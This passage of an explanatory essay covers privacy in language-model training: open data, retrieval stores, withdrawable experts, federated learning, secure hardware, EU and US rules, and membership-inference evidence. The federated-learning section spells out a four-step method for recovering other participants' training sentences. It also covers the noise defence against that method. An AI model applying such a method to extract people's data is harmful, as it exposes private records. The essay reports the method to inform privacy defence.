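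Qwen3 trained on 18 times as many tokens as the longer Comma run, so its lead can't be attributed to Comma's use of open data alone. Kandpal and colleagues made a better comparison by training small models identically, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on their open text averaged 40.8, compared with 43.7 for one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection. Models trained on earlier open collections averaged 36.2 to 37.6.

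The amount of open text is probably a bigger obstacle than its quality. Even for the 1-trillion-token run, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat many of their better sources six times. Qwen3 8B is a small model from 2025, so the gap between open-data models and the best current ones is wider than the table shows.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) later used the same collection to train TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion parameters. The model outperformed other open-data models of its size but trailed models trained on unlicensed text.

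### Consent and personal facts at web scale

An open licence does not amount to consent to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose such a licence may never have considered language models. The licence also comes from the owner of a text, who is often not the person it describes. For example, a court decision can be in the public domain and still include details of someone's divorce or illness.

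Kandpal and colleagues used pattern matching to remove email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which leaves facts like these in place. They didn't apply this step to every source, and one exception was the collection from the US Government Publishing Office. Official documents can contain personal details, such as the phone number that GPT-2 could complete.

Finding out who has licensed what is difficult too. People often repost others' work under a licence they had no right to grant, and Kandpal and colleagues left out several large collections for this reason. They searched 52 snapshots of the web for licence markers to find openly licensed pages. A marker might apply only to a photo on the page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything. Asking every author would be far harder. They also cite an estimate that paying authors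 even low wages for their text would cost billions of dollars.

The developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, let website owners opt out instead. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text. The developers excluded sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, including from copies of the web made in earlier years. This respects more people's wishes than ignoring the blocks, but it assumes that owners who didn't block crawlers gave permission. The decision also belongs to the website's owner, so someone who posted on a forum years ago has no say.

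Hernández-Cano and colleagues also filtered out personal information and used a training objective called Goldfish, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model can't learn whole passages word for word. Goldfish suppressed verbatim copying even of text the model had trained on 128 times. But an attacker might still detect membership from the tokens that remained in the loss.

King and Saade want policymakers to consider requiring developers to remove personal data from the training pipeline. But a filter could easily miss an anonymous account of an identifiable person's illness.

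### Retrieval instead of training

A builder can also keep sensitive text out of the weights and let the model look it up when needed. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, built such a system with a model of 1.3 billion weights:

1. They trained the model only on public-domain text and permissively licensed software.
2. They ran the riskier text through the model. For each token, they stored the token together with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text before it.
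3. When the model predicts a token, the software finds the stored vectors closest to the current one and checks which tokens followed them.
4. The software mixes these results with the model's own prediction.

In symbols, the probability of the next token y after the text x is

P(y | x) = λ · P_model(y | x) + (1 − λ) · P_store(y | x)

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the model's own prediction counts.

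Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Across eight kinds of text, adding the store lowered perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0. A Pythia model of similar size, trained mostly on riskier text, reached 11.3, so the store closed about 90% of the gap. On clinical notes, the store lowered perplexity from 19.0 to 6.6, while Pythia, which had no store of such notes, reached 13.1. Clinical notes often repeat each other's wording, which may explain why looking them up helped so much.

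A simpler method, which finds a relevant passage and adds it to the prompt, closed only 27% of the gap. But it works with models whose weights the user can't access, and newer and larger models can probably make better use of these passages. Both methods were much slower than using the model alone.

Removing text from the store ends its influence immediately. Min and colleagues tested this by measuring perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter books. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other six books in the store and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 of the model without a store. A hospital could likewise remove one patient's notes without retraining the model.

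If the hospital released only the weights, a membership attack couldn't detect the notes, because the model never trained on them. But the attack could work on the complete system. If the outsider could run the patient's note through it and read the token probabilities, the loss would be very low because the stored copy would match almost exactly. Min and colleagues also acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent the model from copying text out of the store.

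Retrieval therefore hides membership only from people who can't query the store, so patients must trust whoever controls access. The hospital could limit each search to notes the doctor using the system is already allowed to read. This suits a model that drafts letters, because the doctor mostly needs facts about the current patient.

### Modules that a data owner can withdraw

Retrieval gives a model facts but few new skills. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way for organizations to contribute to a model's training without handing over their data. The FlexOlmo model is a mixture-of-experts model, with several separate modules, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

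Each data owner receives the same public model, freezes it, and trains a new expert alongside it on their own data. Because every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, the experts can work together without joint training. The owner then shares the expert and a vector that helps the router decide when to use that expert.

The researchers used seven collections, such as news, Reddit posts and maths, to stand in for private datasets. On a broad set of tests, the public model averaged 42.4 and the full FlexOlmo, with 37 billion weights, averaged 52.4. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the data apart reduced performance little, if at all.

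To withdraw its data, an owner removes its expert and the matching router vector. In the researchers' test, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed it on unrelated tasks. No other expert had trained on the news data. A slight trace of withdrawn data could remain if the builder used an optional step that adjusts the whole router, because that step uses public texts chosen for their similarity to the private ones. Repeating the step without the withdrawn dataset would remove the trace.

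Withdrawal works only for whole datasets, so if one patient withdrew consent, the hospital would have to retrain its expert. Withdrawal also doesn't affect copies of the expert that other people have already downloaded.

While an expert is in use, it can leak its training data like any other trained model. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the maths collection and checked whether any of ten attempts closely reproduced the rest. A model trained on the maths data alone reproduced 1.6% of the documents this way, and FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7%. The public model, which had not trained on that data, reproduced 0.1%, probably because some continuations were easy to predict.

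This was an extraction test, and membership inference may well be easier. Everyone has the public model the expert started from, and EZ-MIA was so effective because it compared a fine-tuned model with its base. The experts in this study each trained on 50 billion tokens, which should reduce the trace of any one document, but a hospital's expert would have far less data. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

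### Federated learning

In federated learning, the owners also keep their data, but they train one model together. If several hospitals take part, a central server sends each one the current model. Each hospital computes an update from its own notes and returns only the update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and sends out the new version. Shi and colleagues report that few builders use this method for language models, because coordinating the training is expensive and the models perform worse.

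The updates can reveal a lot about the text used to compute them. *TIGER* (2026) distinguishes a server that follows the rules but studies the updates from a malicious one that alters the model so the updates reveal more. The other participants seemed less dangerous because they see only the combined result.

In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that a participant can recover other participants' sentences word for word. Their attacker follows the rules and uses only information that every participant receives. By comparing the model before and after a round, the attacker works out the average update G. If c participants took part, the average of everyone else's updates is

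R = (c · G − G_own) / (c − 1)

where G_own is the attacker's own update. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker works out which tokens the others used. In some models, training changes a token's entry in the input table only if that token appeared in the text.
2. The attacker builds candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the update and by how natural each sentence sounds to the model.
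3. For each candidate, the attacker computes the update it would have caused and checks whether R contains the same pattern at a consistent strength.
4. The attacker subtracts the confirmed sentences from R and starts again, because removing them makes the remaining ones easier to find.

In one test, four other participants each trained on 32 short passages from film reviews. The attack first recovered 51 of the 128 passages, and repeating the steps raised this to 100, with no false recoveries. In tests with more text than earlier attacks could handle, it recovered up to 80.2% of sentences, while the earlier attacks recovered none.

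The attack works fully only on models with a certain internal layout, such as Pythia and GPT-J, and a reduced version for other models is less precise. Recovery falls towards zero when the updates combine very large amounts of text. On emails, the attack recovered every passage of up to 48 tokens but far fewer passages of 96 tokens, which is shorter than many clinical notes. At 96 tokens, a third of the sentences it reported were wrong.

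Membership inference would probably be easier than recovery, because an attacker who already has the patient's note can skip the guessing and start at the third step. Encrypting the individual updates so that the server sees only their sum wouldn't prevent the attack, because it uses only the combined update.

Shrikanth and colleagues found that adding random noise to the shared update reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level they tested. Clipping made no difference, probably because shrinking the whole update leaves its patterns intact, unlike clipping each record's gradient as DP-SGD does.

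Without such protection, federated learning mainly changes whom patients have to trust. No central organization holds all the notes, but each hospital has to trust the server and the other participants. Anyone who obtains the finished model can still attack it in the same ways as a centrally trained one.

### Secure hardware

A hospital that rents computers to train a model may not want the computers' operator to see its notes. It could use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. The hospital would send encrypted notes that only the program inside could decrypt. The processor can also attest to which program it ran by signing a statement that others can check.

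Zingg and colleagues discuss this technology as a way to verify how a builder trained a model. They conclude that it "only shifts the trust", because users then have to trust that the hardware is secure and rely on whoever vouches for it, typically the processor's manufacturer. So far, researchers have shown it to be practical only for small models and for fine-tuning.

Secure hardware protects notes during training but doesn't change what the model learns from them. If the hospital released the weights, the outsider could attack them as easily as if the model had been trained on an ordinary computer. Keeping the model inside the hardware would hide its weights, but its answers could still reveal membership.

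### Smaller models on fully understood data

Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who argues that partial fixes keep failing, proposes avoiding huge web-trained models where possible and instead training a "reasonably-sized" model for a specific task, entirely on data its builder fully understands. That data would be a sensitive dataset and, if useful, a public dataset with nothing sensitive in it.

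His main reason is that differential privacy can protect each person only if the builder knows which data belongs to whom, which is possible for a hospital's notes but not for billions of web pages. He adds that larger models memorize more, in less predictable ways, and lose more accuracy under private training. He also expects the smaller models to be better at their task and easier to correct.

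This is plausible for narrow tasks such as reading X-rays. But understanding the data doesn't hide membership by itself. The datasets in Knolle and colleagues' study linked most images to the patient they came from, and models trained on them still exposed some patients. The protection in Desfontaines's proposal comes from differential privacy.

Drafting letters is harder because the model needs a broad command of language, which it can't learn from one hospital's notes. The hospital could start with Comma and fine-tune it privately. Unlike VaultGemma, Comma has no proven limit on leakage from its pretraining data, but that data is already public. Comma also did far better than VaultGemma on HellaSwag, but it has seven times as many weights and the test settings may have differed. The resulting model would still be less capable than one trained on the wider web.

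Even for a narrow task, it is hard to know all the data behind a model. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights for interpreting medical evidence. In the final training stage for the public version, the developer left out 1,226 articles with restrictive or missing licences. But that stage started from a model trained on medical abstracts whose licences the developer had not checked individually. That model was built on Alibaba's Qwen3, whose training data is not public.

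## Whether private training should be required

Many useful models have to learn from personal records, however carefully their builders choose the data. If the law required a proven limit on leakage, those builders would have to use private training. Current European law requires only evidence that the risk is low.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. To tell the two apart, regulators consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the organization that holds the data or by somebody else. They weigh factors including cost, time, the available technology and what else an attacker might know.

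The Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered no, because a model's weights can retain information from the training data. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The EDPB also says attackers may achieve membership inference in realistic scenarios.

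Both probabilities must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average isn't enough. LiRA almost always identified the most exposed image in the classifiers that Aerni and colleagues tested, even though it found few members on average. If that image were a patient's X-ray, the builder would have trouble calling the model anonymous.

The EDPB does not require differential privacy. It tells regulators to consider whether a developer used it, along with the developer's choice of sources, filtering of personal data and measures against overfitting, and says that no single factor is decisive. Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

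A builder can also decide not to claim that the model is anonymous. The GDPR then applies to the model, so the builder needs a legal basis for using it. For health records, the builder also needs one of a few exceptions.

Still, a builder who claims anonymity has a reason to train privately. The EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks, and the legal test takes account of technological developments. If a regulator can't confirm from the builder's documents that the measures worked, it can find that the builder has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. A guarantee with a small epsilon for each person would be strong evidence, because it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

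Jebreel and colleagues report that the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, considers that membership attacks may violate the confidentiality of training data. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* links both the office's 2025 guidance and the GDPR test to the share of members that an attack identifies at a low false positive rate. Neither paper describes a duty to train privately.

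The second paper also describes a way for builders to estimate that share with little computation, using the model's losses on its training data and on held-out data. In image classifiers, training moves many difficult members from a high loss to a low one, so the records that still have a high loss are mostly non-members. The more non-members stand out in this way, the more members LiRA is likely to find. Across ten types of classifier and four datasets, the estimate typically differed from LiRA's true positive rate by 3.6 percentage points. For GPT-2 models, the AUC of a plain loss threshold was a better estimate, with a typical error of 1.8 points. A builder could use these estimates to compare versions of a model, but they measure the model as a whole and can't show that every person's risk is insignificant.

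### Proposed changes in 2026

The European Commission has proposed a narrower definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus reform package. Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) quotes the proposed text, under which information would not be personal for an organization that can't itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. Under this definition, if the hospital in the running example gave its model to a software company without patient records, the company might be able to treat the model as anonymous, even if an insurer with such records could attack it.

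The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the revised GDPR definition went further than the case law and might lead companies to look for loopholes, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported that member states had removed it from a draft within weeks. The Council's compromise text of 21 May 2026 also left it out, along with a proposed legal basis for AI processing. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the reform was still before the Council, so the existing definition was still in force then.

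### American guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical guidance but doesn't regulate companies. In March 2025 it finalized guidelines that help organizations judge claims about differential privacy. They don't set one answer for every use. "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness," co-author Gary Howarth said in NIST's announcement.

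A claim of differential privacy should specify both epsilon and the privacy unit. The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) considers an epsilon of 1 or less strong protection in most cases. Many organizations have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments suggest that the higher ones don't always give meaningful privacy. Near and Darais argue that the privacy unit is in many ways more important than epsilon, and recommend protecting all of a user's data as the safest default. A guarantee for each taxi trip, for example, hides any single trip but may not hide where the passenger lives.

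### Arguments about a default

Policymakers could still make private training the default for personal data and require builders to justify not using it. The case for this is strongest when a builder plans to release the weights, because released weights can't be recalled and attacks improve. For example, a hospital that tested its fine-tuned model with a loss threshold might have concluded that the model leaked little, even though EZ-MIA could later identify many of the records in its training data. If the hospital had already released the weights, it could not have protected those records from the new attack.

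Jebreel and colleagues reply that the protection should be in proportion to the threat, which they consider weak, and suggest that regulators might relax their requirements. They advise builders to check first whether the data could reveal anything sensitive with certainty. If it could, they recommend avoiding overfitting and changing the risky parts of the data:

- **Sampling** means training on a random part of the records, so that an attacker who finds a match can't be sure it is the right person.
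- **L-diversity** means making sure that people who look alike in the data don't all share the same sensitive value.
- **Partial synthesis** means replacing unusual details with invented ones.

Sampling wouldn't protect the hospital's patients, because everyone in the sample would still have HIV. L-diversity would help more, since the hospital would have to add notes from patients without HIV. Partial synthesis could remove the cancelled ferry from the patient's note, but somebody would first have to recognize it as a risk. These measures can reduce harm with fewer drawbacks than noise, but they don't limit what an attacker can learn about a detail the builder overlooked.

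Jebreel and colleagues also cite the GDPR test in support of their rule that an attack is unrealistic if it costs as much as training the target model. The legal test is different because it concerns what an attacker is reasonably likely to do. Suppose the hospital fine-tuned its model for $50 and an attack cost $500. The attack would be unrealistic under their rule, but an insurer could easily afford it.

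Another argument for making private training the default is that the people who bear the risk seldom profit from the model. When a hospital uses a model to save its doctors' time, a patient whose diagnosis leaks may never learn that the model existed. A company that trains privately may also lose customers to a competitor whose model leaks but performs better. A rule that applied to both companies would remove that disadvantage.

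But patients can also lose from private training, because a less accurate model may serve them worse, especially if they have rare conditions. If a model suggests diagnoses, a patient might reasonably prefer better predictions to a lower risk of an unlikely attack. A sensible default would therefore allow an exception if the builder could show that private training would leave the people in the data worse off. The builder's own convenience wouldn't justify an exception.

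A default could also produce guarantees that offer little protection in practice. If a rule required "differential privacy" without further requirements, a builder could comply with an epsilon of 20 for each sentence. Even with both epsilon and delta, people who don't know how the two relate can misjudge a guarantee. In an example from Near and Darais, a builder can describe the same guarantee as an epsilon of 1.45 with a delta of 1 in 100, or as an epsilon of 4.39 with a delta of 10⁻²⁰. Someone who compared only the epsilons would think the first was stronger.

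Near and Darais also point out that private processing doesn't protect people from other releases based on the same data. A hospital that privately trained a public model could still expose its patients by releasing a second, ordinary model trained on the same notes. A useful rule would therefore have to specify the privacy unit, both numbers and every stage of training that used the data. Near and Darais hope certification will eventually spare non-experts from judging such details.

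### The accountability objection

People can also use membership inference to detect misuse of data. A novelist may use it to find out whether a company trained on her book without permission, and a regulator may want to check whether a hospital left out a patient who had refused consent. The mathematical limit on attacks doesn't depend on who runs them or why, so a strong privacy guarantee for each document also prevents an author from reliably detecting that hers was used.

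Private training benefits the builder in two ways. It protects the people in the data and makes it harder for them to discover that the builder used their data. The builder also controls the training records, so outsiders who can't test the model have to rely on what the builder tells them.

The EDPB's opinion could make this problem worse. The EDPB says that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the builder can show that the model is anonymous and that using it involves no personal data. Regulators can still act against the training itself, but a company that used private training on records it had no right to use might be allowed to keep the model.

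### Why ordinary tests don't prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) partly answer this objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, arguing that ordinary membership tests could never have provided the proof that private training would take away. To convince a judge, an author has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result for a model that hadn't been trained on the text. This requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had been trained on everything except that text. Outsiders don't know what else was in the training data, and even if they did, retraining a large commercial model would cost too much.

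Researchers have tried to estimate the false positive rate by running the test on texts that the model can't have trained on, usually ones published after its training. These differ from older texts in topic and vocabulary, but the estimate can be wrong even without such differences. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article would still have a low loss on it, while no model would have a low loss on any of the comparison articles. The estimated false positive rate would be zero, but the real rate for that article would be 50%.

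Comparing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection makes the two groups more alike, but it doesn't test older texts. The builder may also have copied a particular website long before the stated end date. If so, all the articles under test could be non-members even though the builder had used thousands of earlier ones from the same site.

Authors could instead compare a published text with their unpublished drafts. But a final version usually reads better than a draft, so a model may predict it more easily even without having trained on it. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on her books would still predict "Harry Potter" much better than "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites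 and encyclopedia articles about him. A fair comparison would require changing the name everywhere on the web and training the model again.

This argument weakens the case for pooling evidence from a publisher's articles and drafts. It doesn't apply to the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, who chose documents to include at random and so had valid non-members. A builder who did the same could let an auditor run a sound test.

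Zhang and colleagues' argument is about proof, but a test can be useful without providing it. A suspicious result might give a journalist a reason to ask questions or help persuade a court to order a company to disclose its training data. Private training would remove many of these leads, so the argument doesn't fully answer the objection.

### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence whose false positive rate outsiders can calculate or reasonably estimate. They don't discuss whether these would work on privately trained models, but much of the answer follows from the definition of differential privacy.

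**Planted canaries.** A news site could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of an article's web page, where a crawler would copy it but readers wouldn't notice it. Later, the site computes the model's loss on that number and on all the other numbers it could have picked. A model that never trained on the page has no reason to favour the real one. If the real number ranks among the best k of N possible numbers, the false positive rate is at most

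k / N

so a place in the top 1% gives a false positive rate of at most 1%.

Private training would defeat a canary in a single document. With an epsilon of 2 for each document and a negligible delta, the real number could rank in the top 1% in at most 7.4% of training runs. If two documents contained the same number, the limit would be 55%, and with three it would be 99.8%. A publisher could therefore still detect the use of many articles, although success wouldn't be guaranteed. Even without private training, attacks on the planted passages in CroissantLLM were far from reliable when the passages were repeated 1,000 times. Deduplication might also remove repeated canaries, so the publisher would do better to plant a different number in each article and pool the results. If the guarantee covered all of the publisher's documents as one unit, the 7.4% limit would apply however many canaries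 the publisher planted.

A watermark spreads a similar signal over ordinary text. Software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a language model then uses green words slightly more often as it writes. A model trained on enough of this text also uses them more often, which the text's owner can detect by counting green words in the model's output. This method suits companies that publish machine-written answers better than novelists, who would have to let software choose some of their words.

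Watermarks are more likely to survive private training with a guarantee for each document, because thousands of documents share the same pattern. But they need a lot of text. Zhang and colleagues cite a result where detection worked with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked. For a pretraining set of 13 trillion tokens, like VaultGemma's, 5% would be 650 billion tokens. Watermarks are therefore more practical for detecting unauthorized fine-tuning. Like canaries, they would fail if the guarantee covered everything from one owner.

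**Extraction.** If a short prompt makes a model output a long, distinctive passage from an article, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. A 50-token passage usually has so many plausible alternatives that the rate is close to zero. This reasoning holds only if the prompt doesn't contain the passage and the passage isn't predictable, such as a list of numbers in order.

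Text extracted from a model is the evidence that private training is most likely to eliminate. VaultGemma, for example, reproduced none of the training passages that its builders tested. A model could still reproduce a passage that appears in many documents, but that might not show whose copy the builder had used. Private training would also remove part of the injury, since a model that can't reproduce an article can't give readers a free copy. The author could still complain that the builder used the article without permission.

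Private training would leave large publishers with some ways to detect misuse and individual authors with almost none. A rule that required it should therefore also require builders to keep training records and let regulators inspect them. The EDPB already wants builders' documentation to include the web addresses of their sources. With the builder's cooperation, auditors could also plant canary records in the training data to check the privacy guarantee. The guarantee would be false if they detected those records more often than the stated epsilon and delta allowed.

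### A hospital that fine-tunes on notes

The main threat to the hospital's patients is an outsider who has one person's note and can compare the hospital's model with its public base model. The privacy unit should be the patient, because a guarantee for each note would weaken with every visit. The hospital could limit how many notes each patient contributes and calculate the noise for that limit. Near and Darais warn that a higher limit requires more noise for the same epsilon, so the hospital might use only a few notes from patients who come often.

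If the hospital wants to release the weights, it should have to fine-tune privately. The model could probably still learn the clinic's style. Adding notes from other clinics would make any remaining leakage less revealing.

The case for requiring private training is weaker if only the hospital's doctors can use the model, because they can already read many of the notes. Strict access controls and a database that supplies facts about the current patient might then be enough. The hospital would have to reconsider if it later offered the model to other hospitals.

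### A company that trains on user conversations

Chatbot users face two threats. Someone who already has a text, such as a confidential memo that an employee pasted in, might find out that a user gave it to the chatbot. The model might also repeat a user's secret to a stranger. Because chatbot companies train on millions of examples, the first threat is probably small for most users, but a secret that someone mentions repeatedly is more exposed.

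The unit of privacy should be the user. Suppose a woman talks to the chatbot about her depression once a week for a year. With an epsilon of 1 for each conversation, the total for all 52 would be 52, which guarantees practically nothing. A limit that reset every month would protect what she said in any one month but not the fact that she kept returning to the subject. With an epsilon of 1 for each user, the guarantee would cover the whole year. It still wouldn't fully protect someone whose illness several users had discussed.

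Training on users' conversations is a good case for making private training the default. Unlike someone who copies web pages, the company knows which account each conversation came from. With a very large number of users, it can add enough noise to protect each one and still learn what they have in common. It would lose rare facts from the conversations, but it can usually get facts elsewhere. The company should also let users refuse to have their conversations used for training. The EDPB notes that users have a right to object under the GDPR if the company relies on its own "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for training.

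### An open-weight model pretrained on the web

Membership attacks are a minor threat here, since they work poorly on most pretraining data and usually reveal only that a public text was in a public collection. The greater danger is that the model reproduces a phone number or an old accusation for people who would never have searched for it. The builder can't withdraw the weights if this happens.

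No available privacy unit fits this threat well. A guarantee for each sequence or document weakens when many pages repeat the same fact, and the builder can't reliably group web pages by the people they describe. Private pretraining also greatly reduces accuracy, as VaultGemma showed. The accountability objection is also strongest here, because the data includes the work of millions of authors who never gave permission.

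A requirement to pretrain privately would therefore cost a great deal and still leave widely repeated facts unprotected. The builder should instead remove personal details and duplicates, leave out sites that mostly contain information about private individuals, and test for extraction before release. It should be especially careful with the small, selected datasets used late in training, since these can be much easier to detect than ordinary web text. These measures probably wouldn't show that the risk is insignificant for every person, so a builder in Europe should expect the GDPR to apply to the model.

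### An image model tuned on photographs of a few people

Suppose a studio fine-tunes an image generator on 20 photographs of each of three actors so that it can produce new pictures of them. Anyone who sees the output can tell whose photographs the studio used, so membership is hardly a secret. The threat is that somebody will use the model to make pictures the actors never agreed to, or to recover one of the original photographs.

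Private training doesn't fit this purpose. If the guarantee protects each person, an epsilon of 1 means that the model can be at most 2.7 times as likely to draw a recognizable picture of an actor as a model that never trained on her. Unless the base model could already draw her, the tuned model would be useless to the studio. If the guarantee protects each photograph instead, it can help hide the details of one picture, such as the room in the background, but the epsilon for all 20 pictures of an actor would be 20.

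The law doesn't treat such a model as anonymous either. The EDPB gives the similar example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. The studio needs the actors' informed agreement on what it may generate. It should keep the weights to itself and delete them when the agreement ends. It should also leave out any photograph an actor wouldn't want a stranger to see.
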